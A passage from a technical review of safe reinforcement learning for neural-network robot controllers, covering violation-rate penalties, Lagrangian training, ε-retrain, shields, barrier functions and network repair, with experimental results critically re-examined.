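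Marzari and colleagues separate step-wise verification, which checks one decision, from multi-step verification, which checks whole trajectories. A violation rate is a step-wise measure. Their comparison of tools lists three multi-step methods and more than a dozen step-wise ones. They report that multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks, and they list rare events over long horizons as an open problem.

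Statistical methods reduce computation by simulating the closed loop instead of enclosing every trajectory. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes guarantees with two numbers. The first bounds the share of trajectories that fail, and the second bounds the chance that the first bound is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. The overview calls the first number a safety violation rate, but it is a rollout failure rate, not a share of inputs. These guarantees may not cover the worst trajectory.

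*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines the two approaches. It samples starting states, checks each one against the worst-case variation in the environment, and derives a bound for the unknown distribution they came from.

These guarantees depend on how the starting states are sampled. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) looks for the largest region of starting states in which a policy stays safe, and draws the starting states uniformly from that region. The test is closed-loop, so it accounts for the states the policy visits after each start. But it weighs all starting states equally, as the violation rate does with inputs, so a policy that usually starts where failures are most common will fail more often than it does in the test.

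## Can the rate serve as a cost signal during training?

A sampled violation rate can replace the usual collision signal during training, and in simulated navigation it has worked at least as well. Marchesini and colleagues penalized some robots in proportion to their violation rate and others by a fixed amount per collision. In an unfamiliar room, the first group reached more goals with fewer collisions. The evidence that this training lowers the violation rate itself is weaker, because the rate varies about as much between training runs as between methods.

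### What an indicator cost leaves out

Suppose a robot collides once in an episode of 500 steps. Its indicator cost is 1 on that step and 0 on the other 499. The 1 doesn't show which earlier turn put the robot on a collision course. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) addresses this problem for recorded runs of a simulated car and a robot arm. Each recording stops at the first unsafe step, and the only safety label is whether such a step occurred. The indicator cost also gives no information about nearby situations, since it is 1 whether the network would have driven forward on 5% of similar inputs or on 95%.

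Many safe training methods use a second network, the cost-value function, to predict how much cost will follow from each state. This network learns about danger only from collisions, so Marchesini and colleagues argue that an agent must visit many unsafe states before it learns to avoid them. That is a poor fit for a task that aims for few collisions.

The simplest way to use an indicator cost is to subtract a constant from the reward whenever the cost is positive. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* has two such baselines, with constants of 1 and 1,000, called "violation penalty", although they don't involve a violation rate. If the constant is too small, the robot may drive through obstacles despite the penalty, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to stand still. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a constant, the Minmax penalty, that makes the learned behavior minimize the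 probability of reaching unsafe states, and estimates that constant during training. This supports using a well-designed reward instead of a separate cost function, but the agent still receives the signal only at unsafe states.

### The usual alternative: a Lagrange multiplier

Constrained training sets a budget for the cost instead of a price. The aim is to maximize the expected return J_r while keeping the expected total cost J_C at or below a budget d. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single objective,

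J_r − λ(J_C − d),

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, usually by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose the budget is 5 collisions per episode, η is 0.1 and λ is 1. If the policy averages 8 collisions, λ rises to 1.3. If the next policy averages 3, λ falls to 1.1.

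The penalty weight λ can be unstable, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains one reason. For a fixed policy, the best λ between 0 and some maximum is 0 if the cost is under the budget and the maximum if it is over, so λ jumps between the two when the cost crosses the budget, even if the algorithm knows the cost exactly. Adding a quadratic term to the objective for λ makes the change gradual. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) compares the standard method, in which λ oscillates, with an augmented version that is steadier and reaches the safety threshold sooner.

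A steadier price doesn't make the cost less sparse. The algorithm still learns about danger from collisions, usually through a cost-value function.

### From sampled inputs to a penalty

Marchesini and colleagues replace the indicator cost with an estimate of the violation rate around the current state. At each such state, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. Find the properties whose precondition contains the current state. If the middle laser reading is 0.03, the forward rule applies, because its precondition covers readings from 0 to 0.05.
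2. Draw m random inputs from the precondition of each of these properties.
3. Run the current network on all of them.
4. Count the inputs on which the network chooses the forbidden action.
5. Divide the count by m times the number of properties found in step 1, and subtract the result from the reward.

An extra layer in the network speeds up the counting by subtracting the forbidden action's score from every score. The largest difference is 0 exactly when the forbidden action has the highest score. In the paper's example, m is 1, the network has three actions, and the rule forbids the first, driving forward. On the sampled input the scores are 3, 1 and 2, so the differences are 0, −2 and −1. The largest is 0, so the network would drive forward, and the penalty is 1.

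Marzari works through an example with two samples in his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*. On the first sample, the network's scores are 1, 3 and 2, so it chooses the second action and follows the rule. On the other, the scores are 4, 2 and 3, so it goes forward and breaks it. One violation in two samples gives a penalty of 0.5. If the robot has just earned 0.04 for getting closer to its target, its reward for the step is −0.46.

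The division in step 5 can weaken the penalty where more rules apply. Suppose a robot has an obstacle close ahead, and the network breaks the rule against driving forward on 80% of that rule's precondition, so the penalty is 0.8. If there is also an obstacle on the left and the network never breaks the rule for that side, the penalty falls to 0.4, although the robot has less room to move and is just as likely to drive forward.

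How early the signal arrives depends on the version of the method. A hand-written precondition applies from some distance away from the obstacle, so the robot can receive a penalty before it hits anything. A variant that Marzari and colleagues published in 2023 collects its own properties during training and computes the rate only after a collision. Its signal is therefore as rare as an indicator cost and adds information only through its size. That size can't exceed 1, the fixed amount that their comparison method subtracts per collision, so any advantage of this variant can't come from punishing collisions more heavily.

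### How the penalty reaches the network

The learning algorithm treats the violation penalty as part of the reward instead of adjusting the network's weights directly from the violation rate. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every sampled decision unchanged, so the rate has a slope of zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to adjust them. PPO, the main algorithm in these experiments, makes an action more likely if more reward followed it than expected.

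The penalty therefore falls on the actions the robot took rather than on the network's choices at the sampled inputs. Suppose an obstacle is close ahead, the network goes forward on 60% of the precondition, and the robot correctly turns left. The robot loses 0.6 on this step, the same as if it had gone forward, so the penalty on this step doesn't favor turning. The penalty does discourage the earlier actions that led into the danger zone and encourage actions that lead out of it, because staying out of the zone avoids later penalties.

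In the previous section's formula, the penalty most directly lowers P(entry), the chance that the robot meets the inputs a rule covers, and lowers the violation rate only indirectly. A robot trained this way may collide less because it keeps its distance from obstacles, while its network still makes many mistakes near them.

A more direct method is possible for policies that sample their actions from a probability distribution. Marzari formally defines the penalty as the average probability, over nearby inputs, that the policy picks the forbidden action. This probability varies smoothly with the policy's weights, so a developer could add it to the training loss to reduce it at every sampled input. Subtracting a count of violations from the reward, however, works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm.

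The penalty also changes whenever the policy does. Reinforcement learning theory normally assumes that the reward for an action depends only on the current state and action. With a violation penalty, the same action in the same state may receive a penalty of 0.8 early in training and 0.1 later. Marzari tested a remedy that adds the policy's own output parameters and the current training step to the network's inputs, to identify which stage of training a reward belongs to. With fixed obstacles, this version performed worse over the same amount of training, though he thinks it may catch up eventually. His remaining experiments use the version without these inputs, which has a weaker theoretical basis.

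Marchesini and colleagues compare the penalty to a Lagrange multiplier, since both adapt during training. But a multiplier has the same value in every state, and it rises until the policy meets a limit that the developer chose. The violation penalty varies from state to state, has no such limit, and shrinks as the policy improves, so the pressure to remove the last violations is weak. At a violation rate of 2%, for example, a robot loses 0.02 per step in the danger zone, so it takes 50 such steps to cancel the reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

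The penalty also weights all inputs equally, as the rate does. If the precondition is the square from the first section, policy A is penalized 0.125 on every step inside it and policy B 0.02, although only B drives into a stationary obstacle. An indicator cost would penalize only B.

A smaller box corrects this. If the precondition is a box of width 0.05 next to B's input at d = 0.05 and g = 0.95, B goes forward everywhere in the box and the penalty is 1. But a penalty from such a small box is close to the indicator cost it replaces, so the size of the precondition determines how much the two differ.

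### Results in the training rooms

Marchesini and colleagues tested the penalty on the simulated TurtleBot3 in 4-by-4-metre rooms with fixed or moving obstacles and at most 500 steps per episode. In half of the rooms a collision ended the episode, and in the other half the robot could pass through obstacles but each contact produced a cost. They compared PPO on reward alone, PPO with a fixed penalty per collision, PPO with the violation penalty, and a Lagrangian version of PPO, training each method with ten seeds. They set the Lagrangian version's cost budget to the average cost of the collision-penalty version. A value-based algorithm performed worse than PPO in the rooms where collisions ended the episode, so they did not test it in the other rooms.

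In the rooms with passable obstacles, PPO trained on reward alone reached the most goals and had the most collisions. The Lagrangian version kept to its budget most of the time but reached the fewest goals and didn't learn to navigate effectively among moving obstacles. The violation penalty matched or beat the collision penalty on both goals and collisions. By the end of training, its sampled violation rate was about 2.2 points lower than the collision penalty's with fixed obstacles and 4.6 points lower with moving ones.

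Marchesini and colleagues convert these gaps into 1,320 and 2,760 fewer unsafe decisions. Both numbers equal the gap multiplied by 60,000, so they appear to count sampled inputs. Marzari spells out the same conversion in his thesis, multiplying a gap of 4.5 points by 10,000 samples and three properties to get 1,350 "fewer collisions". These "collisions" are decisions that a network would have made on random inputs, not times a robot hit something.

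After training, the team measured the policies' violation rates with ProVe. The totals are the sums of the rates on the forward, left and right rules.

| Method | Fixed: forward rule | Fixed: total | Moving: forward rule | Moving: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.25 ± 0.07 | 1.24 | 0.24 ± 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Collision penalty | 0.27 ± 0.15 | 1.21 | 0.32 ± 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Violation penalty | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.31 |
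| Lagrangian PPO | 0.19 ± 0.0 | 1.21 | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.37 |

The violation penalty has the lowest total in both kinds of room, but the four methods are close together with fixed obstacles. The Lagrangian policy's three rates add up to 1.17, not the published 1.21, which puts it even closer to the others. The violation penalty's total is lower than the collision penalty's by 0.10 with fixed obstacles and 0.13 with moving ones. If the three rates vary independently, these gaps are about 0.7 and 1.4 standard errors, so a different set of ten seeds could easily reverse them.

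With moving obstacles, every method that took cost into account had a total less than half the 1.00 for reward alone. This is much stronger evidence that some safety signal helps than that the violation rate is the best one. The Lagrangian policy did better than the violation penalty on the forward rule (0.08 against 0.22), but that policy hadn't learned to navigate in this task, so it may just have driven forward less often.

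The table has no units. If the figures are proportions, as assumed in the percentages quoted earlier for these policies, training on reward alone leaves a violation rate of 25% on the forward rule in rooms with fixed obstacles. In their 2023 paper, Marzari and colleagues label figures of the same size as percentages, which would make the rate 0.25%. Proportions fit the other evidence better. With moving obstacles, the gap between the two penalties, averaged over the three rules, is 4.3 points if the figures are proportions and 0.043 points if they are percentages. Sampling during training gave a gap of 4.6 points. The ranking is the same either way, but a 25% violation rate would be a serious problem, while a 0.25% rate might not be.

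### Safety without competence

Marchesini and colleagues then tested the best policy from each seed in a room that was not used in training. This room was larger, at 6 by 6 metres, and contained fixed and moving obstacles of different shapes. The last column of the table gives the collision cost divided by the number of goals reached.

| Method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
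| Reward alone | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Collision penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 7.3 |

This is the 2023 paper's best evidence for the violation penalty. Compared with the collision penalty, it cut the collision cost by 30% and raised the number of goals by 20%. With ten seeds, these gaps are about 2.9 and 2.3 standard errors. The results also varied much less from seed to seed, which matters to a developer who can do only a few training runs.

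The Lagrangian policy and the policy trained with the violation penalty had nearly equal collision costs (18.2 and 17.9), but the Lagrangian policy reached only a third as many goals. Its collision cost per goal was therefore three times as high, and higher even than that of the policy trained on reward alone. A robot can meet a limit on total cost by steering around obstacles or by going nowhere, and going nowhere may be easier to learn. A cost measured per episode or per step therefore needs a measure of task success beside it, just as a violation rate does.

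The comparison shows that meeting a budget is not enough to make a policy useful, but it doesn't show that constrained training always has the effect seen here. The budget came from the cost of another method in the training rooms, and a looser one might have let the robot learn more. The 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues also describes the multiplier as hard to tune.

### The drone and the ablations

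To test the method outside navigation, Marchesini and colleagues trained a simulated drone in Safe-DroneRun, a standard safety benchmark. Writing rules for a drone by hand is difficult, so they used a property that the algorithm generates itself. Whenever the drone reached an unsafe state, the algorithm put a box of size 0.05 around that state and forbade the action that had led there, along with any action equal to it after rounding.

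Over ten seeds, the violation penalty gave the best balance of reward and cost. The Lagrangian version had trouble staying within its budget of 20 and earned less reward than both penalty methods. But the drone experiments reused the settings from the navigation experiments without tuning. That may hurt a Lagrangian method more than a penalty, because the multiplier's behavior depends on its step size and on the scale of the costs.

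A further experiment, in the room with fixed passable obstacles, compared preconditions of two shapes. The first version gave every input an interval of the same width. The second gave each input its own interval and let the target's distance and heading take any value. The second version performed better, and Marchesini and colleagues attribute this to its penalty covering the unsafe behavior for every possible target position. The first version still did better than the collision penalty, so the method doesn't seem to need carefully designed preconditions to be useful.

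The other experiment removed the automatically generated property. With only hand-written rules, fewer than one property on average covered an unsafe state, so some unsafe states lay outside every precondition and the robot received no penalty there. With the generated property, at least one property always applied.

The average number of applicable properties also grew during training. Marchesini and colleagues take this to mean that the remaining unsafe states were rare corner cases where several rules overlap. The generated property forbids only the action that the robot took, so hand-written rules are still needed where several actions are unsafe at once.

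### The extended version

In 2025, Marzari and colleagues published a journal article that extends the method with a probabilistic guarantee on the sampled rate and with more tasks. Marzari's thesis covers the same work in detail. The guarantee is that a sample of

m ≥ (3/θ²) ln(2/δ)

inputs puts the estimate within θ of the true violation rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 5 points and 99% confidence, this is about 6,360 samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with about 1,060, so the formula is more cautious than it needs to be. The guarantee applies to the estimate for one network at one moment in training. It doesn't cover the safety of the final policy, and Marzari writes that how to provide such a guarantee remains unclear for his method and for constrained training alike.

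The thesis gives the robot 22 laser readings instead of 11, and the algorithm builds its properties from the collisions that occur during training. The thesis compares the algorithm with RCPO and P3O as well as the collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO. RCPO adds a penalty to the reward, weighted by a learned multiplier, and P3O scales its penalty by how far the estimated cost exceeds the budget.

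The next table shows the results in the unfamiliar room, averaged over seeds, and the formal violation rate of each method's best policy for the two training rooms, averaged over the three rules.

| Method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal | Rate, fixed obstacles | Rate, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation penalty | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.01% | 0.03% |
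| Collision penalty | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.93% | 0.10% |
| P3O | 6.3 ± 1.5 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 0.37 | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| RCPO | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 2.1 ± 1.9 | 0.43 | 1.14% | 0.16% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 | 0.53 | 1.08% | 0.16% |

The violation penalty again has the best result in every column, but by small margins. Its collision cost is 0.6 lower than the collision penalty's, or about 1.8 standard errors, and the two reached nearly the same number of goals. With fixed obstacles, four of the five violation rates lie between 1.01% and 1.14%. These four can't be ranked because each comes from a single policy.

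The methods with a budget or a multiplier had collision costs of 2.1 to 2.3, but they reached 4.0 to 6.3 goals instead of more than 8. On the rule against turning right, the Lagrangian policy had a violation rate of 0.5%, compared with 1.81% for the violation penalty, but Marzari found that the Lagrangian policy had learned to stay in place.

The results for the violation penalty, the collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO in the unfamiliar room are the same as those Marzari and colleagues published in 2023. The thesis therefore adds two methods to their experiment rather than repeating it. The violation penalty also depended heavily on where its properties came from. With hand-written rules alone, its collision cost in this room was 84.9 instead of 1.8.

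The collision penalty did much better than in the experiment by Marchesini and colleagues, with a collision cost of 2.4 instead of 25.5 and two more goals reached. Much of the improvement probably came from the robot's new sensors, which covered the full circle around it. If so, better sensing prevented far more collisions than the choice of penalty did.

If the 2023 figures are proportions, the violation rates in the thesis are also far lower than most of them. Marzari explains that he narrowed the preconditions of the three rules, using what the algorithm had learned about where collisions happen. The two sets of rates therefore can't be compared.

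Marchesini and colleagues proposed the violation penalty so that agents would need to visit fewer unsafe states while learning. But in Marzari's room with fixed obstacles, the penalty reduced collisions more slowly than the other methods at first and overtook them only later in training. Marzari explains that the robot must experience a variety of unsafe situations before the algorithm has enough properties to work with. The delay is harmless for a robot that learns in simulation, where the final policy matters most, but the early collisions could be a reason to choose another method for a robot that learns on real hardware.

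Collecting properties and estimating the rate add at most 30% to the training time of plain PPO, about as much as the additional value functions in the competing methods add.

Marzari also ran the method on three standard tasks in which a simulated ball, car or two-legged runner must move fast without breaking a safety limit. He reports that the method had the best trade-off between reward and cost over ten seeds, while Lagrangian PPO sometimes exceeded its budget and otherwise did about as well as the collision penalty. He also moved two of the navigation policies to a real TurtleBot3. When the path ahead looked clear, the Lagrangian policy tended to take the shorter route and clip obstacle corners, while the policy trained with the violation penalty took a longer way around. He shows this on video but gives no counts of runs or collisions.

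### Evidence from outside the group

Independent tests are scarce. The University of Verona's record of the journal article by Marzari and colleagues lists one citation in Scopus and one in Web of Science. The method's developers ran all the comparisons above, chose the tasks and set the budgets of the competing methods. They also used older forms of the Lagrangian method, without the two 2026 papers' corrections for an unstable multiplier. A steadier multiplier might narrow the gap in goals reached, since a multiplier that swings to its maximum can make a robot learn to stand still.

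*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) computes a graded penalty differently, using a safety filter, a program that checks each action the policy proposes and changes it if it would be unsafe. The penalty grows with the size of the change. It arrives before any collision, as the violation penalty can, but it also depends on the action the policy has just proposed. A safe proposal receives no penalty even if the network would choose badly on nearby inputs, so the penalty directly favors safe actions. If the filter also corrects the actions during training, the policy should converge to one that never needs correcting.

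The drawback is that someone has to build the filter first. Marchesini and colleagues note that barrier functions, a common basis for such filters, require an accurate model of the system. The violation penalty needs only the network and either a set of rules or a collision signal, so it is easier to apply to a robot whose movements are hard to model.

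## How are violating regions used to retrain, repair or guard a policy?

A list of violating regions shows where a policy breaks its rule, which a violation rate does not. Policy B from the first section has a rate of 2%, but that number doesn't show whether the violations are scattered over the square or concentrated in one corner. The list shows that they all lie where the obstacle is very near and the goal is almost straight ahead. A developer can then start training episodes in that corner, override the network whenever the robot gets there, or change the network until a verifier finds no more violations.

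### Restarting training where the policy failed

Training episodes usually start from a random state, so a policy that seldom collides gets little practice in the situations that lead to collisions. The violation penalty from the previous section changes the reward in such situations. A method called ε-retrain, from *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, changes how often the policy meets them:

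1. When an unsafe event such as a collision occurs, take the state one step before it and build a box around that state, with an interval of fixed width ω for each input. This box is a retrain area.
2. Compare the new box with the stored ones. Two boxes are similar if, for every input, their lower ends differ by at most β and so do their upper ends. Merge similar boxes into the smallest box that contains both.
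3. At the start of each episode, draw the starting state from a stored box with probability ε, and from the whole state space otherwise.
4. Lower ε in a straight line as training goes on, until it reaches a minimum.

For example, with β = 0.03, the intervals [0.03, 0.08] and [0.05, 0.10] for one laser reading count as similar and merge into [0.03, 0.10]. Without merging, a frequent kind of accident could fill the store with near-copies and account for most of the restarts.

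A retrain area is a box marking where a violation occurred once. The network may act correctly in most of the box, so the box's volume is not a violation rate. The method also needs a simulator that can start from a chosen state, which rules out most training on physical robots.

### The improvement bound

The method comes with a bound on how far an update can fall short of its predicted return. Algorithms such as TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, predict the return of a new policy from the states that the old policy visited. Let α be the largest chance, in any state, that the two policies choose different actions. Let k be the largest advantage, meaning the most by which any single action does better or worse than the policy's average. The prediction is then off by at most

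4α²γk / (1 − γ)².

With ε-retrain, k becomes (1 − ε)k + εk′, where k′ is the largest advantage on runs that start in a retrain area. Since k′ can't exceed k, the restarts never loosen the bound. For γ = 0.99 and policies that disagree on at most 1% of decisions, the original bound is about 4k. If k′ is half of k and ε is 0.5, the bound drops to about 3k.

This guarantee covers only the return, so violations may not fall. The return is also averaged over both kinds of starting state, so an update could raise the average while making ordinary episodes worse. Marzari et al. note in a footnote that the theory behind the original bound does not hold for most practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

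In theory, ε should decay towards zero so that training doesn't get stuck on a poor set of starting states. But the best settings in the paper's search had a minimum ε of 0.5, so about half of the episodes still started in retrain areas at the end of training.

### What ε-retrain achieved

The experiments consisted of 1,600 training runs, 50 for each of eight methods on each of four tasks. The methods were PPO, TRPO and their Lagrangian versions, each with and without ε-retrain. In two tasks, a simulated robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In the third, an agent manages a small power grid, and in the fourth, a robot navigates.

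The Lagrangian methods allow a budget of unsafe steps, which in navigation was 20 collision steps per 500-step episode. The table gives the share of training steps on which the agents violated their constraint.

| Task | Lagrangian PPO | With ε-retrain | Lagrangian TRPO | With ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged runner) | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
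| Power grid | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Navigation | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

ε-retrain helped greatly on the two running tasks, made little difference in navigation and did harm on the power grid. The paper attributes the harm to restarting the agent while the grid was unstable. An episode that starts in a dangerous state tends to collect more violations even if the policy is no worse, so this measure is biased against ε-retrain. The gains on the running tasks are therefore more impressive, and the power-grid figures may overstate the harm.

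All the methods met their budgets by the end of training, so ε-retrain mainly helped agents meet them sooner. On the running tasks, the plain Lagrangian methods finished with higher rewards. On the power grid, agents trained with ε-retrain ended up running the grid better, although they broke the constraint more often during training.

The navigation experiments also include violation rates computed with a verification tool, using three retrain areas and a rule that the robot's speeds must stay below those that would cause a collision. The table gives each method's average over all its runs, first without ε-retrain and then with it.

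| Algorithm | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.017% → 0.011% | 0.59% → 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% → 0.014% | 0.69% → 0.67% | 0.8% → 1% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.013% → 0.006% | 0.05% → 0% | 0.1% → 0.012% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.00005% → 0.0004% | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.58% → 0.46% |

The rate is lower with ε-retrain in 10 of the 12 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, since each row compares the same two sets of policies three times. If they were independent and the method made no difference, a result at least this good would occur about 2% of the time. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, and several of the gaps are tiny.

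The bigger weakness is that all three test areas came from the boxes that ε-retrain had collected during its own training, so its policies had practised in similar situations far more than the others had. The comparison shows that practice in a region tends to reduce violations there, but not whether the rate also fell in the rest of the input space. Measuring violations of a broad rule, such as "do not go forward when an obstacle is close ahead", would have tested this.

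The ε-retrain paper also reports tests of TRPO policies on a real TurtleBot3 in awkward situations, some with part of the laser scan blocked. The policy trained with ε-retrain took longer and safer paths, while the one trained without it tended to drive straight into a collision. The paper shows this on video but gives no count of runs.

### Looking up violating regions at run time

A guard leaves the network unchanged and intervenes when the network is about to make a mistake. Corsi and colleagues sketched a simple one in 2021. ProVe returns the violating boxes along with the violation rate, so a controller can check before each action whether the current input lies in one of them.

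The robot arm, for example, takes about 0.01 seconds to turn a joint by 2 degrees. For the trained policies, which had low violation rates, searching the whole list of boxes took less time than that, so the check wouldn't delay the arm. At a violation rate of about 12%, the search took about 1.02 seconds, about 100 times as long as the movement. A low violation rate therefore also makes a policy faster to guard. However, the search time depends on the number of boxes, and a region with a jagged edge needs many more boxes than a compact one of the same volume.

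To enforce a rule about a single decision, a program can check at every step whether the current input meets the rule's precondition and the network's chosen action is forbidden. If so, it can take the permitted action with the best score instead. This check doesn't require a list of violating regions. The list is useful when the check is slow, or when the guard should act before the robot reaches a violating input.

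### Switching a slow shield on and off

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses violating regions to deal with shields that are slow to run. A shield is a safety filter that replaces any action that breaks a set of logical rules. It normally runs at every step and can take much longer than the policy itself.

They trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks and kept the five best for each. One task was Particle World, where an agent with four distance sensors moves around a small arena, and the other was mapless navigation with a wheeled robot. The Particle World policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found violations in all five. A shield that ran all the time brought collisions to zero and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as long to compute.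 The method of Corsi and colleagues turns the shield off wherever the policy is safe without it:

1. Split the input space into boxes with ε-ProVe, the sampling tool described earlier, and mark each as safe or unsafe.
2. Check every "safe" box with the verifier Marabou, and mark it unsafe if Marabou finds a violation.
3. Merge the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. In Particle World there were about 60,000 before merging.
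4. Optionally, turn the list of boxes into a shorter logical formula.
5. At each step, check whether the current input lies in an unsafe box, and run the shield only if it does.

Merging can include safe inputs, which adds time but does not reduce safety. The offline work took about 1.5 to 2.5 hours for each Particle World policy on a computing cluster, nearly all of it in step 2. The table compares how long episodes took for the same policy with and without a shield.

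| Task | Shield always on | Share of steps with shield on | Shield only in unsafe boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40× | 29–45% | 13–21.5× |
| Mapless navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1.3–62% | 1.5–3.6× |

The savings are large, but the guard still runs far more often than it needs to. In Particle World, the shield was on for three to eight times as many steps as it changed. This happens because a box counts as unsafe if it contains even one violating input, and merging boxes adds to the excess. For example, all of Policy B's violations fit in one box that covers 4% of the square, twice the violating area. With the uneven visits from the section on failure rates, the robot is in that box on 52% of its visits and breaks the rule on 26%.

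Looking up the boxes also takes time. For one navigation policy, the shield ran on only 1.3% of steps and should have added about 5% to the computing time, but the episodes took 60% longer. Step 4 was meant to speed up the lookup but ran slightly slower than the plain list, so Corsi and colleagues left it out of these measurements.

The multiples depend on the setting. The Particle World network has two layers of 16 neurons and takes almost no time to run. The shield contained 1,000 formulas, but its one rule, not to step further than the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction, can be checked by comparing two numbers. The experiment is therefore a stand-in for shields whose rules are hard to check.

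The safety guarantee has limits too. Corsi and colleagues skipped step 2 for mapless navigation to save time, so the "safe" boxes for that task rest on sampling alone. They also typically counted a violation only when the wrong action scored highest by a set margin, as in the 780-policy study. A "safe" box, where the shield is off, can therefore contain inputs on which the wrong action scores highest by less than that margin. In mapless navigation, an obstacle can also sit between two laser beams, where no rule based on the readings can detect it.

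### Steering around violating regions

A guard can also adjust an action instead of replacing it. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) record the states that led to collisions during training and enumerate the violating regions around them with ε-ProVe. They then use those regions to set a safe distance for a control barrier function.

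Their barrier function is h = (distance to the obstacle)² − (safe distance)², which is positive when the robot is beyond the safe distance. The guard requires that h never fall faster than a rate proportional to h, so the robot must slow down as it gets closer. Suppose the safe distance is 0.5 metres, the constant of proportionality is 1 per second, and the robot drives straight at a wall. At 1 metre, h is 0.75 and the robot may drive at up to 0.375 metres per second. At 0.6 metres, h is 0.11 and the limit is about 0.09 metres per second. If the policy's command exceeds the limit, the guard makes the smallest change to the forward and turning speeds that satisfies it.

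In simulations of a TurtleBot3 and an aquatic drone, the guarded policies had no collisions in 100 runs and reached their targets more often than the unguarded ones. The real TurtleBot3 ran the three best Lagrangian PPO policies. Averaged over ten runs, the guard cut the collision rate from 24.9% to zero and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%. Even if that means ten runs per policy, 30 runs without a collision only rule out collision rates above about 10%.

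These results don't show how much the violating regions contributed. The barrier also keeps the robot a minimum distance from every obstacle that its sensors detect, which should prevent many collisions without any list of regions. Marzari and colleagues compared policies with and without the whole guard, but they didn't include a barrier that uses only the minimum distance.

### Repairing the network

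Repair changes the weights of a trained network until its violations are gone. The usual approach, counterexample-guided repair, alternates between finding inputs on which the network breaks a rule and retraining it to obey the rule on those inputs. *SpecRepair* (2021) does this for networks with a labelled data set, retraining on the original data plus the counterexamples. A penalty weight balances removing violations against accuracy. A fast search looks for counterexamples first, and a verifier runs when the search finds none. One of the test cases is ACAS Xu network 2.1 with the "clear of conflict" rule φ2.

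A reinforcement learning policy has no data set of correct actions, and the harm from an action may appear only several steps later. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, get around this by letting the policy learn from its own violating regions:

1. Compute the exact violating regions for every rule. A network with the common ReLU activation is linear on each of many small pieces of its input space, so each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.
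2. Run one training episode from each corner of each region, and give the worst reward from earlier training to any action that breaks a rule.
3. Update the policy on the new episodes together with the old experience.
4. Repeat until no violating region remains and the average reward is above a threshold.

This resembles ε-retrain, but the starting states come from a search of the whole precondition instead of from accidents, so the method can also find regions that training never reached. The number of pieces to search can double with every neuron, so the method is practical only for small networks, even though a quick test that discards safe pieces early made the search about five times faster. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rocket landing and its supervised counterpart on HorizontalCAS, the aircraft system from the selection experiment. They report that it repaired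 every network on several rules with negligible loss of performance.

This is a stronger result than a reduced violation rate, because the stopping rule ensures that a repaired network has a rate of exactly zero on every rule it was checked against. The method already measures the violating regions at each round, so it could also report how the rate falls from round to round with almost no extra computation.

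In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) repair policies to satisfy safety rules about whole runs. A counterexample is a starting state from which the policy eventually reaches an unsafe state. Simulating a full run after every small change to the weights would be slow, so they train a second network, the safety critic, to predict how close a run will come to danger. The algorithm first corrects the critic until it classifies all known counterexamples as unsafe, then changes the policy until the critic classifies them as safe. The paper contains no experiments, so it reports no violation rates.

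### Building verification into training

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues) verifies a policy during training instead of repairing it afterwards. The method divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the ends of a box as its input, so the network must choose one action for the whole box. It then uses a formula for the environment to compute which boxes each action can lead to, which gives a finite map of everything the system can do. A standard program called a model checker tests this map against rules such as "the car always reaches the hilltop eventually". If a rule fails, the method splits the boxes where it failed, trains the network again and repeats the check.

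For a car that must climb a hill, one such box might cover positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. Splitting it at position 0.1 lets the network choose a different action in each half. The method splits only the inputs that the failed rule mentions, because halving every input would make the number of boxes grow too quickly.

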